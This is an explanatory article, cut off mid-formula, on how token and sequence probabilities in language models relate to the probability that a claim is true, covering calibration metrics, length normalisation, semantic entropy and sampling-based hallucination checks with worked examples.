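# From Token Likelihood to the Probability That a Claim Is True in Language Models

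## What does a token probability measure, and what would a truth probability be?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or part of a word. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

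These token probabilities measure how likely the text is, but someone reading an answer usually wants to know how likely it is to be true. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difference in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, a person who probably does not exist. The model named *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, which is a plausible title, but an internet search found no such book. Researchers call false but plausible output like this a hallucination, and much of the work on detecting it involves finding a good confidence score. A confidence score is any number that should be higher when an answer or claim is more likely to be correct.

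### From raw scores to the probability of a string

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A hidden state has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small open models that Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues tested in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

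Raw scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. The temperature, T, is a setting chosen by the person running the model, and T = 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability drops to 0.51 at T = 2 and rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5, although the order of the tokens and everything the model has learned stay the same. A token probability therefore means little unless the temperature is known.

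To get from tokens to a whole string, one multiplies. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, and once "all" is in place it gives "the" 0.77. Suppose that "fish" then gets 0.90. The chain rule of probability says that

p("all the fish") = 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

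Each factor depends on all the text before it. For example, 0.77 is the probability of "the" after "So long and thanks for all". The product of the factors is the sequence probability. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, at temperature 1, the model will continue the opening with exactly these three words about 30 times in 100. The phrase is the title of a comic novel and makes no claim, but its sequence probability is as well defined as that of any statement of fact.

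### The string, the answer and the claim

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has a true answer. A model might write "Canberra" with probability 0.30, "It's Canberra" with 0.12 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.18. It might put another 0.35 on various ways of answering Sydney and the remaining 0.05 on other things.

The sequence probability of "Canberra" is 0.30. That number is specific to one wording. The probability that the model gives Canberra as its answer, in whatever words, is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.60. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this answer probability as a sum over all the strings that share a meaning:

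P(answer a) = Σ p(z), over every string z that means a

Nobody can list all those strings, so in practice researchers sample a number of answers and count.

The truth probability is the probability that the claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. No sum over the model's strings defines it. Since the claim is already true, its probability must describe how well the evidence supports it, not a chance event in Australia. In a form that can be tested, it would describe how often claims with this much support turn out to be true. The calculation that gives Canberra a token probability of 0.60 doesn't ensure that the truth probability is also 0.60. A model whose training text discussed Sydney more might give Canberra 0.40, although Canberra would still be the capital.

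Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to distinguish the probability of a text from the probability of an event. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about a toss will reproduce how often writers mention heads, which need not be 60%. A model asked to predict the toss should answer "heads" every time, because that wins most often, so the ideal probability of that answer is 1. Both are sensible targets for an output probability, but neither is the coin's chance of landing heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the chance of an event should have the model state it in its text. They also see a category error in comparing the probability a model puts on its answers with its accuracy, aekind of comparison that other researchers use to show that models are overconfident.

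Their argument shows that answer probability need not match accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues found conditions under which it does.

### What training on text rewards

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, links token probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token at each position in a vast amount of text. Its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

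Guo, Pleiss and colleagues note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal those of the process that generated the data. Suppose 100 documents share the same opening, and 90 of them continue with one token and 10 with another. A model that gives the common token a probability of 0.90 has an average loss of 0.325. A model that gives it 0.99 has a higher average loss, 0.470, because its loss on the other 10 documents is much larger. These losses don't depend on whether the 90 documents are right, so if those documents repeat a myth, the model with the lowest loss still gives their token a probability of 0.90.

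Token probabilities often track the truth because what people write depends on what is true. Most documents that name Australia's capital name Canberra because it is the capital. But token probabilities can mislead when what people write differs from the facts. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also discuss a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults believed that the Earth is flat. A model that faithfully reproduced that population's views would output the claim that the Earth is flat in about one in ten conversations. Web text is a worse sample of opinion than a survey because it over-represents unusual events and dominant points of view.

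In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether prediction favours the truth when correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability each model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

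When the errors were random, the largest model in this main test, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones stayed below 50%. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The truth did win against one false rule of a different design, with 55.6% on the correct solution, and he has no measured explanation for that. These models are tiny by present standards and the problems are artificial, so the percentages may not hold for a commercial chatbot. Still, the truth had a modest advantage over random errors and mostly none over a systematic falsehood repeated as often as the truth. This may matter outside the test because the misconceptions that circulate among people are often systematic.

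Few users talk to a base model. Developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good responses and then on rewards for responses that people or automatic checks approve. This moves the token probabilities away from the frequencies of web text. Wagner and Abend point out that because a reward attaches to a single response, the reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the best response. In practice developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution, so the final distribution lies between the earlier one and that extreme. After post-training, a probability of 0.95 on an answer may partly reflect how strongly training favoured a single reply.

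### How to test a confidence score

Checking whether a confidence of 70% was right requires a large group of claims. A score is calibrated if 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score, so a score that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on medical questions.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct, in bins of width 0.2:

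| Confidence | Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 0.95 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 right, 0.85 wrong | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.80 right, 0.70 right, 0.65 wrong | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 0.60 right, 0.55 wrong, 0.50 wrong | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.22, or about 0.14. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the score is overconfident.

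The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With bins of width 0.1, the same ten answers have an ECE of 0.19. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that nobody can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. A small difference in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

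The other common measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The three correct answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 each score higher than all four wrong ones, which accounts for 12 pairs. Those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than three wrong answers, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The correct answer has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

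A set of scores can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Dividing all ten scores by ten keeps their order, so AUROC is still 0.83, but the average confidence is now 0.074 for answers that are right 60% of the time, and ECE rises to 0.53. If every answer instead gets a score of 0.60, average confidence equals accuracy and ECE is zero, but the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same point with a constant forecast of 0.5.

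| Score given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Original scores divided by ten | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The Brier score penalizes both faults, and the original scores do best on it here.

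Which measure matters depends on the use. Sending the least reliable tenth of a model's answers to a human checker requires only a good ranking, but deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable, given the harm a mistake would do, requires accurate values. A truth probability in the full sense would have to be calibrated and also separate true claims from false ones.

### Where to read a confidence score

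Researchers have looked for such a score in four places, which correspond to the four families of methods in the survey by Shorinwa and colleagues. The first is the token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation but are available only if the company running the model discloses them. The second is the spread of meanings across sampled answers. This method requires only the text, since one asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and sees how widely they vary. The third is the model's own assessment of an answer, taken either from the confidence it states in words or numbers (verbalized confidence) or from the probability it assigns to the token "True" (P(True)). The fourth is the model's hidden states, on which researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. A probe requires access to the model's internals and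 usually a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Liang and colleagues classify methods by the stage of the model's computation they use. The stages, in order, are the separate updates that parts of the network add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings. There is no separate stage for the model's own verdict, so they count P(True) as a token probability and group verbalized confidence with the meanings. Each stage is a function of the one before, so information can be lost but not added. By this argument, a final hidden state contains all the information about an answer's correctness that the token probabilities computed from it contain, and possibly more. Experiments are needed to find out whether a probe can extract the extra information, if there is any.

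## Why can't the probability of a sentence be read as the probability that it is true?

Suppose a model can answer the question about Australia's capital in only four ways: "Sydney" with probability 0.35, "Canberra" with 0.30, "It is Canberra" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.10. Software that always outputs the most probable string will answer "Sydney", which is wrong. The two Canberra strings have the same meaning, and their probabilities add up to 0.55, so the correct answer is the most probable meaning even though no single string has that probability.

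### What lowers the probability of a true sentence

A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise it. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.36 and a 200-token answer has one of about 0.00004, even if the longer answer contains no errors.

This problem is extreme in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, point out that most tokens in such reasoning serve grammar or flow and barely affect the final answer, yet the product of token probabilities includes them all. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports an expected calibration error between 32.7% and 42.4% for standard confidence scores over full solutions to mathematical problems.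 The error was 13.0% for a score that counted only the tokens on which two models strongly disagreed.

The two Canberra strings show a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. Different surface forms, or wordings, compete for a fixed amount of probability. One example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

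To test this explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect. Normally the model scores different endings to "The bar closed because", such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, each option comes first and the model always scores the same ending, so different wordings no longer compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to about −20 in the normal order, but the score stayed near −12 in the reversed order. Choosing by raw probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight models and less accurate for three, including the largest, although the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions may have hidden some of the benefit.

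Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change a multiple-choice answer. It cannot do so if

1 − Σ p(listed options) < p(best option) − p(second-best option)

because even giving all the unlisted probability to the runner-up would not put it ahead. If a quiz lists "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", the model above has 0.25 on an unlisted string and a gap of only 0.05 between its top two options, so competition can change the choice, and it does. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options and two worked examples to instruction-trained models nearly removed the danger: competition could have affected at most 5% of answers. Someone who types an open question into a chatbot supplies no such list.

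A statement can also have a low probability because the model could have mentioned something else. After "Canberra is", a model may continue with "the capital of Australia", "a planned city" or "inland". All three are true, so a low probability for "a planned city" is not evidence that it is false. Token probabilities alone do not distinguish uncertainty about what to mention from uncertainty about whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney, which is one reason some methods score a long answer claim by claim.

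Finally, every token affects a sentence's probability, but few of them carry the fact. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". Only "density" matters, but "of" contributed a very large share of the uncertainty. In the paper's measurements on OPT-13b, an open model from 2022, tokens with little bearing on the meaning contributed most of the total uncertainty. Predictable tokens can also hide a doubtful fact. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) shows a translation in which many predictable tokens gave the whole output a good score despite a few very uncertain ones.

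### The usual repairs

The most common repair is to divide out the length. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean

p̄ = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ )

and perplexity is 1/p̄. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95 now scores 0.95 at any length.

Suppose each word in the Canberra example is one token. Only one answer starts with "It", so after "It", "is" and "Canberra" each have a probability of 1. The normalised score of "It is Canberra" is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63. The table also gives two scores explained below.

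| Answer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Lowest token probability | Relevance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It is Canberra | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Normalising ranks a correct answer first only because that answer contains two tokens with probability 1. If the longer string had been the incorrect "It is Sydney", it would also have scored 0.63.

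In practice, normalising for length often over-corrects. Gupta and colleagues studied systems in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is low. On French-to-English translation, using the sum of log-probabilities as the confidence score sent too many long outputs to the larger model, and using the average sent too many short ones. Length was also partly informative, because the small model's longest translations tended to repeat themselves. In *TokUR* (2025), normalising lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on mathematical reasoning, and a score based only on the solution's length was competitive. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that even normalised scores have a length bias. They fit a line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one.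 This removes the linear trend, including whatever part of it reflected real errors.

The choice between raw and normalised probabilities may matter little for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, but in its tests on short answers about images, normalising changed the AUROC by at most 0.01.

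Another option is to use the weakest token, minₜ pₜ, so that routine tokens cannot hide a doubtful one. The minimum is the lowest quantile of the token probabilities, and a higher quantile is less sensitive to a single odd token. But the minimum doesn't show why a token was unlikely. "It is Canberra" gets 0.25 because of the word "It", whose probability reflects a choice of wording as well as a choice of city. Gupta and colleagues also found no quantile that worked everywhere when they used these scores to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. On trivia questions, passing on those whose answers had the lowest minimum did 13% worse than choosing at random, while the 0.4 quantile did 5% better. On Swahili questions, the minimum did 7% better than random and the 0.4 quantile 9% worse. These figures depend partly on whether the larger model could do better, so a poor result doesn't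 prove that a score failed to spot errors.

Token entropy takes into account the alternatives the model did not choose:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. To score a whole answer, one can average the entropy over its tokens or take the highest value. Like the other scores so far, entropy treats "Canberra" and "It" as different outcomes, even though both could start answers with the same meaning.

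Holtzman and colleagues aimed their repair at rare wordings. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ p(answer | question) / p(answer | generic prompt) ]

Suppose "Sydney" has a probability of 0.02 after the generic prompt and "Canberra", which people mention less often, has 0.005. Dividing each answer's probability after the question by these values gives 17.5 for "Sydney" and 60 for "Canberra", so the right answer wins. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, a test of picking sensible continuations of passages, its accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for the length-normalised likelihood. The ratio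 is also not the probability that an answer is right, since it can exceed 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the division lowers the scores of answers that are correct for many questions, and that it generally reduced accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options.

Duan and colleagues instead weight the tokens by relevance. They delete each token in turn and have a second model rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the text remains. A token's relevance Rₜ is 1 minus that similarity, and the uncertainty score is

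Σₜ (Rₜ / Σₛ Rₛ) × (−log pₜ)

The confidence in the table's last column is the exponential of the negative of this quantity, assuming that "It" and "is" add no meaning. "Canberra" then gets all the weight, and it was certain by the time it appeared, so the score is 1.00 even though the model answers Canberra only 55% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the same inflation in written reasoning, where the earlier steps can make the final answer look nearly certain.

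Relevance weighting also gained little in Duan and colleagues' own experiments. Its AUROC, averaged over four chat models and two sets of questions, was 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the unweighted sum and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. Comparing whole sampled answers with one another produced a larger gain, to 0.727.

### How the simple scores do on short answers

In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed many of these scores for the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives AUROC on trivia (TriviaQA), questions in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

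| Score | TriviaQA | MLQA | SVAMP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.619 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.619 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.795 | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.585 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.613 |
| Relevance-weighted | 0.793 | 0.659 | 0.841 | 0.661 |
| First-token probability | 0.806 | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.590 |

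The raw product of token probabilities does well here despite its faults, and normalising it never helped. None of the scores did well on TruthfulQA, as expected if a model gives high probability to falsehoods that people often repeat. Xu and colleagues also found that among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local spike in uncertainty were wrong much more often. Their own score, which tracks these spikes, reached 0.835 on TriviaQA without training on labelled answers.

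The good result for the first token on TriviaQA is surprising, since that score ignores the rest of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, studied a close relative of it. They let the model answer once by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step, and find the first token after any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:". They then take the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

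first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of those candidates. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The test of the first-token score used 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score's mean AUROC was 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning with the greedy answer gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much compute for generation. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so it is safer to conclude that the first token matched sampling than that it did better. The two scores had a mean correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first token alone.

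A likely reason is that the first token of a short answer already identifies the answer. If the first token distinguishes Canberra from Sydney, ten samples only roughly estimate a distribution that the model has already computed exactly. First-token confidence works less well when answers open with words that don't identify them, which may be why it did so poorly on MLQA. It is also useful only for ranking answers. In the Canberra example, it is 0.72 for the greedy answer "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.35 and is false.

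Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical justification for using the raw product of token probabilities. They start from a rule that assigns a penalty of 1 whenever the model produces anything other than its most probable string. The expected penalty is 1 minus that string's probability, and greedy decoding usually finds the string or one close to it. The product therefore measures how much probability the model puts on one string, not whether the string is true. Across six models and three question sets, the product's average AUROC was 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five methods that each sampled ten answers.

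The simple scores remain the baseline to beat because the model already produces the probabilities they need when it writes an answer. Aichberger and colleagues criticise many earlier papers for leaving out the raw product or including only its normalised form. This omission can make a new method look better than it is. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, a method with an AUROC of 0.67 would have beaten the normalised score but lost to the plain sum.

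The grading method can also make the raw sequence probability look like a better confidence score than it is. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight confidence scores under seven ways of marking answers right or wrong. Some common graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these can favour short answers, as the sequence probability does. Under such graders, answer length alone was a competitive confidence score. Under graders that use a language model as judge, which agreed best with human markers, length came last. In Aichberger and colleagues' results, the raw sequence probability's lead on short answers was up to 0.024 with word-overlap grading and about half that with a model as judge. When the models answered in full sentences, its average AUROC under the same judge fell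 from 0.72 to 0.62.

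## How can probability be added up over different wordings of the same answer?

Full sentences are harder to score than short answers because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measures how widely a model's answers spread over distinct meanings, whatever their wording. The algorithm has four steps:

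1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, drawing each answer at random according to the token probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probability in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and put the question before each answer. Without the question, "Canberra" makes no claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" it implies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match.

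If P(c) is the total probability of the strings in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over every group c

In the earlier example, a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.35, "Canberra" with 0.30, "It is Canberra" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.10. The entropy over the four strings is about 1.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Merging the two Canberra strings leaves three meanings with probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to about 0.93 nats. The difference of 0.38 is due only to wording. A model that always gave the same answer would have a semantic entropy of zero, and one that split its answers evenly over three meanings would have 1.10.

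A sample rarely contains every possible answer, so the entropy calculated from it is an estimate. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log P(c) over the groups they found, counting each group once. If all four strings are in the sample, this gives 1.32 nats for the Canberra example instead of 0.93, because the rare Melbourne answer counts as much as the common ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues weighted each group by its probability, as the formula does. They used length-normalised probabilities, whose sum can exceed 1, so they first rescaled the group probabilities to add up to 1.

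Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version that needs only the text of the answers, not their token probabilities. It takes P(c) to be the share of samples in group c. If ten samples contain five Canberra answers, four Sydney answers and one Melbourne answer, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.94 nats. In their tests, this version performed about as well as the full one.

### The first experiments

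Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a given passage. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the largest model. The entropy of the length-normalised string probabilities, with no grouping, had an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning added at most about 0.03. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

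The gain was larger in the 2024 experiments, in which Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems, with 400 test questions in each. For every question they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether that last answer was correct. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

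| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The 0.10 advantage over ungrouped entropy makes sense if sentences can be worded in more ways than short answers can. The comparison did not include raw sequence probability, which would probably have done poorly here, since its performance dropped on full sentences in Aichberger and colleagues' tests.

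GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version of semantic entropy to check 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people. Forty-five of the claims were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the right protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a wrong one. But if a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time, all ten samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer to a mathematical question.

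Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless infer that confabulations are a main category of error in practice. They reason that the classifier on hidden states could in principle catch every kind of mistake, yet it did worse than semantic entropy. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have done badly because it had only 400 training questions per set.

### Scoring one answer instead of the question

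Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish a model's uncertainty about a question from its confidence in a particular answer. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, so in the Canberra example it is 0.93 nats whether the software outputs "Canberra" or "Sydney", and it would not change if the two cities swapped probabilities. Lin and colleagues report that confidence more reliably indicates whether a given response is correct.

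The simplest confidence score of this kind is the share of samples that agree with the answer. If five samples answer Canberra, four Sydney and one Melbourne, the score is 0.5 for "Canberra" and 0.4 for "Sydney". This share estimates the answer probability, which may not match the answer's accuracy. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score matched this sampling baseline on short answers.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the same idea to the sentences of a longer text. They had GPT-3 write a passage, drew 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1, and checked each sentence of the first passage against the others. If GPT-3 has learned about a person, the passages should contain the same facts, and if it is inventing, they should diverge. Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of doing the check:

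- **Text similarity:** find the most similar sentence in each sampled passage and average the similarities, using a measure called BERTScore.
- **Question answering:** generate multiple-choice questions from the sentence, then count how often the sampled passages lead to a different answer.
- **Rarest word:** count the words in all the passages and score the sentence by its least frequent word.
- **Contradiction:** have an entailment model estimate the probability that each sampled passage contradicts the sentence, then average.
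- **Prompt:** ask a language model whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, and score 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else.

The third check treats synonyms as different words. A later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, pools the counts of words with very similar vectors.

The test used 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about individuals, with 1,908 sentences. Human annotators found 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% partly inaccurate and 40% entirely invented. The first two columns of figures below give the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly, and the area is roughly the average precision as more sentences are flagged. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages. Both measures are multiplied by 100.

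| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability | 87.5 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Text similarity | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
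| Prompt (ChatGPT as judge) | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

Only the last two checks were better at finding false sentences than GPT-3's own lowest token probability. The prompt check takes a lot of compute because it calls a language model once for each pair of sentence and sample, but four samples worked nearly as well as 20, with a correlation of 76.5. GPT-3 got almost three quarters of the sentences at least partly wrong, so the test is weak evidence of how well the checks work on text with few errors.

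Manakul and colleagues also replaced the sampled passages with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With the prompt check, this barely changed the score for finding false sentences (93.6), but it raised the correlation with human ratings to 85.9. The score on a harder task, finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, rose from 53.2 to 65.3. This suggests that sampling is better at detecting that GPT-3 has little information about a person than at identifying which sentences it invented.

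The prompt check counts a fact as unsupported when a sampled passage doesn't mention it, so a true but seldom mentioned fact gets a bad score. The contradiction check is less affected because it leaves the neutral verdict out of the calculation.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy depends on the grouping step. Splitting answers that mean the same thing makes the entropy too high, and merging answers with different meanings makes it too low. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each question set and found that the entailment model was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA.

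Some of the remaining errors come from how the method defines two answers as the same. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. One sample with the year and two with the full date would give an entropy of 0.64 nats, although the samples don't disagree.

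A looser rule would fix this case. For the short answers in their biography test, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. But a looser rule can also group answers that contradict each other. Suppose the first sampled answer about Australia's capital is "a city in Australia". "Canberra" and "Sydney" both imply it, so if the program compares new answers only with the first member of a group, all three go in one group. If "Canberra" comes first, "Sydney" gets its own group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can affect the groups even under the strict rule, because the entailment model makes mistakes. They found no noticeable problem in practice.

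Lin and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no decision by giving each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. This can be the share of words the answers have in common or the entailment model's probability that one implies the other, averaged over both directions. The answers then form a graph, with the similarities as the weights of the links. If W is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table holding each answer's total similarity to all the answers, including itself, the normalised graph Laplacian is

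L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

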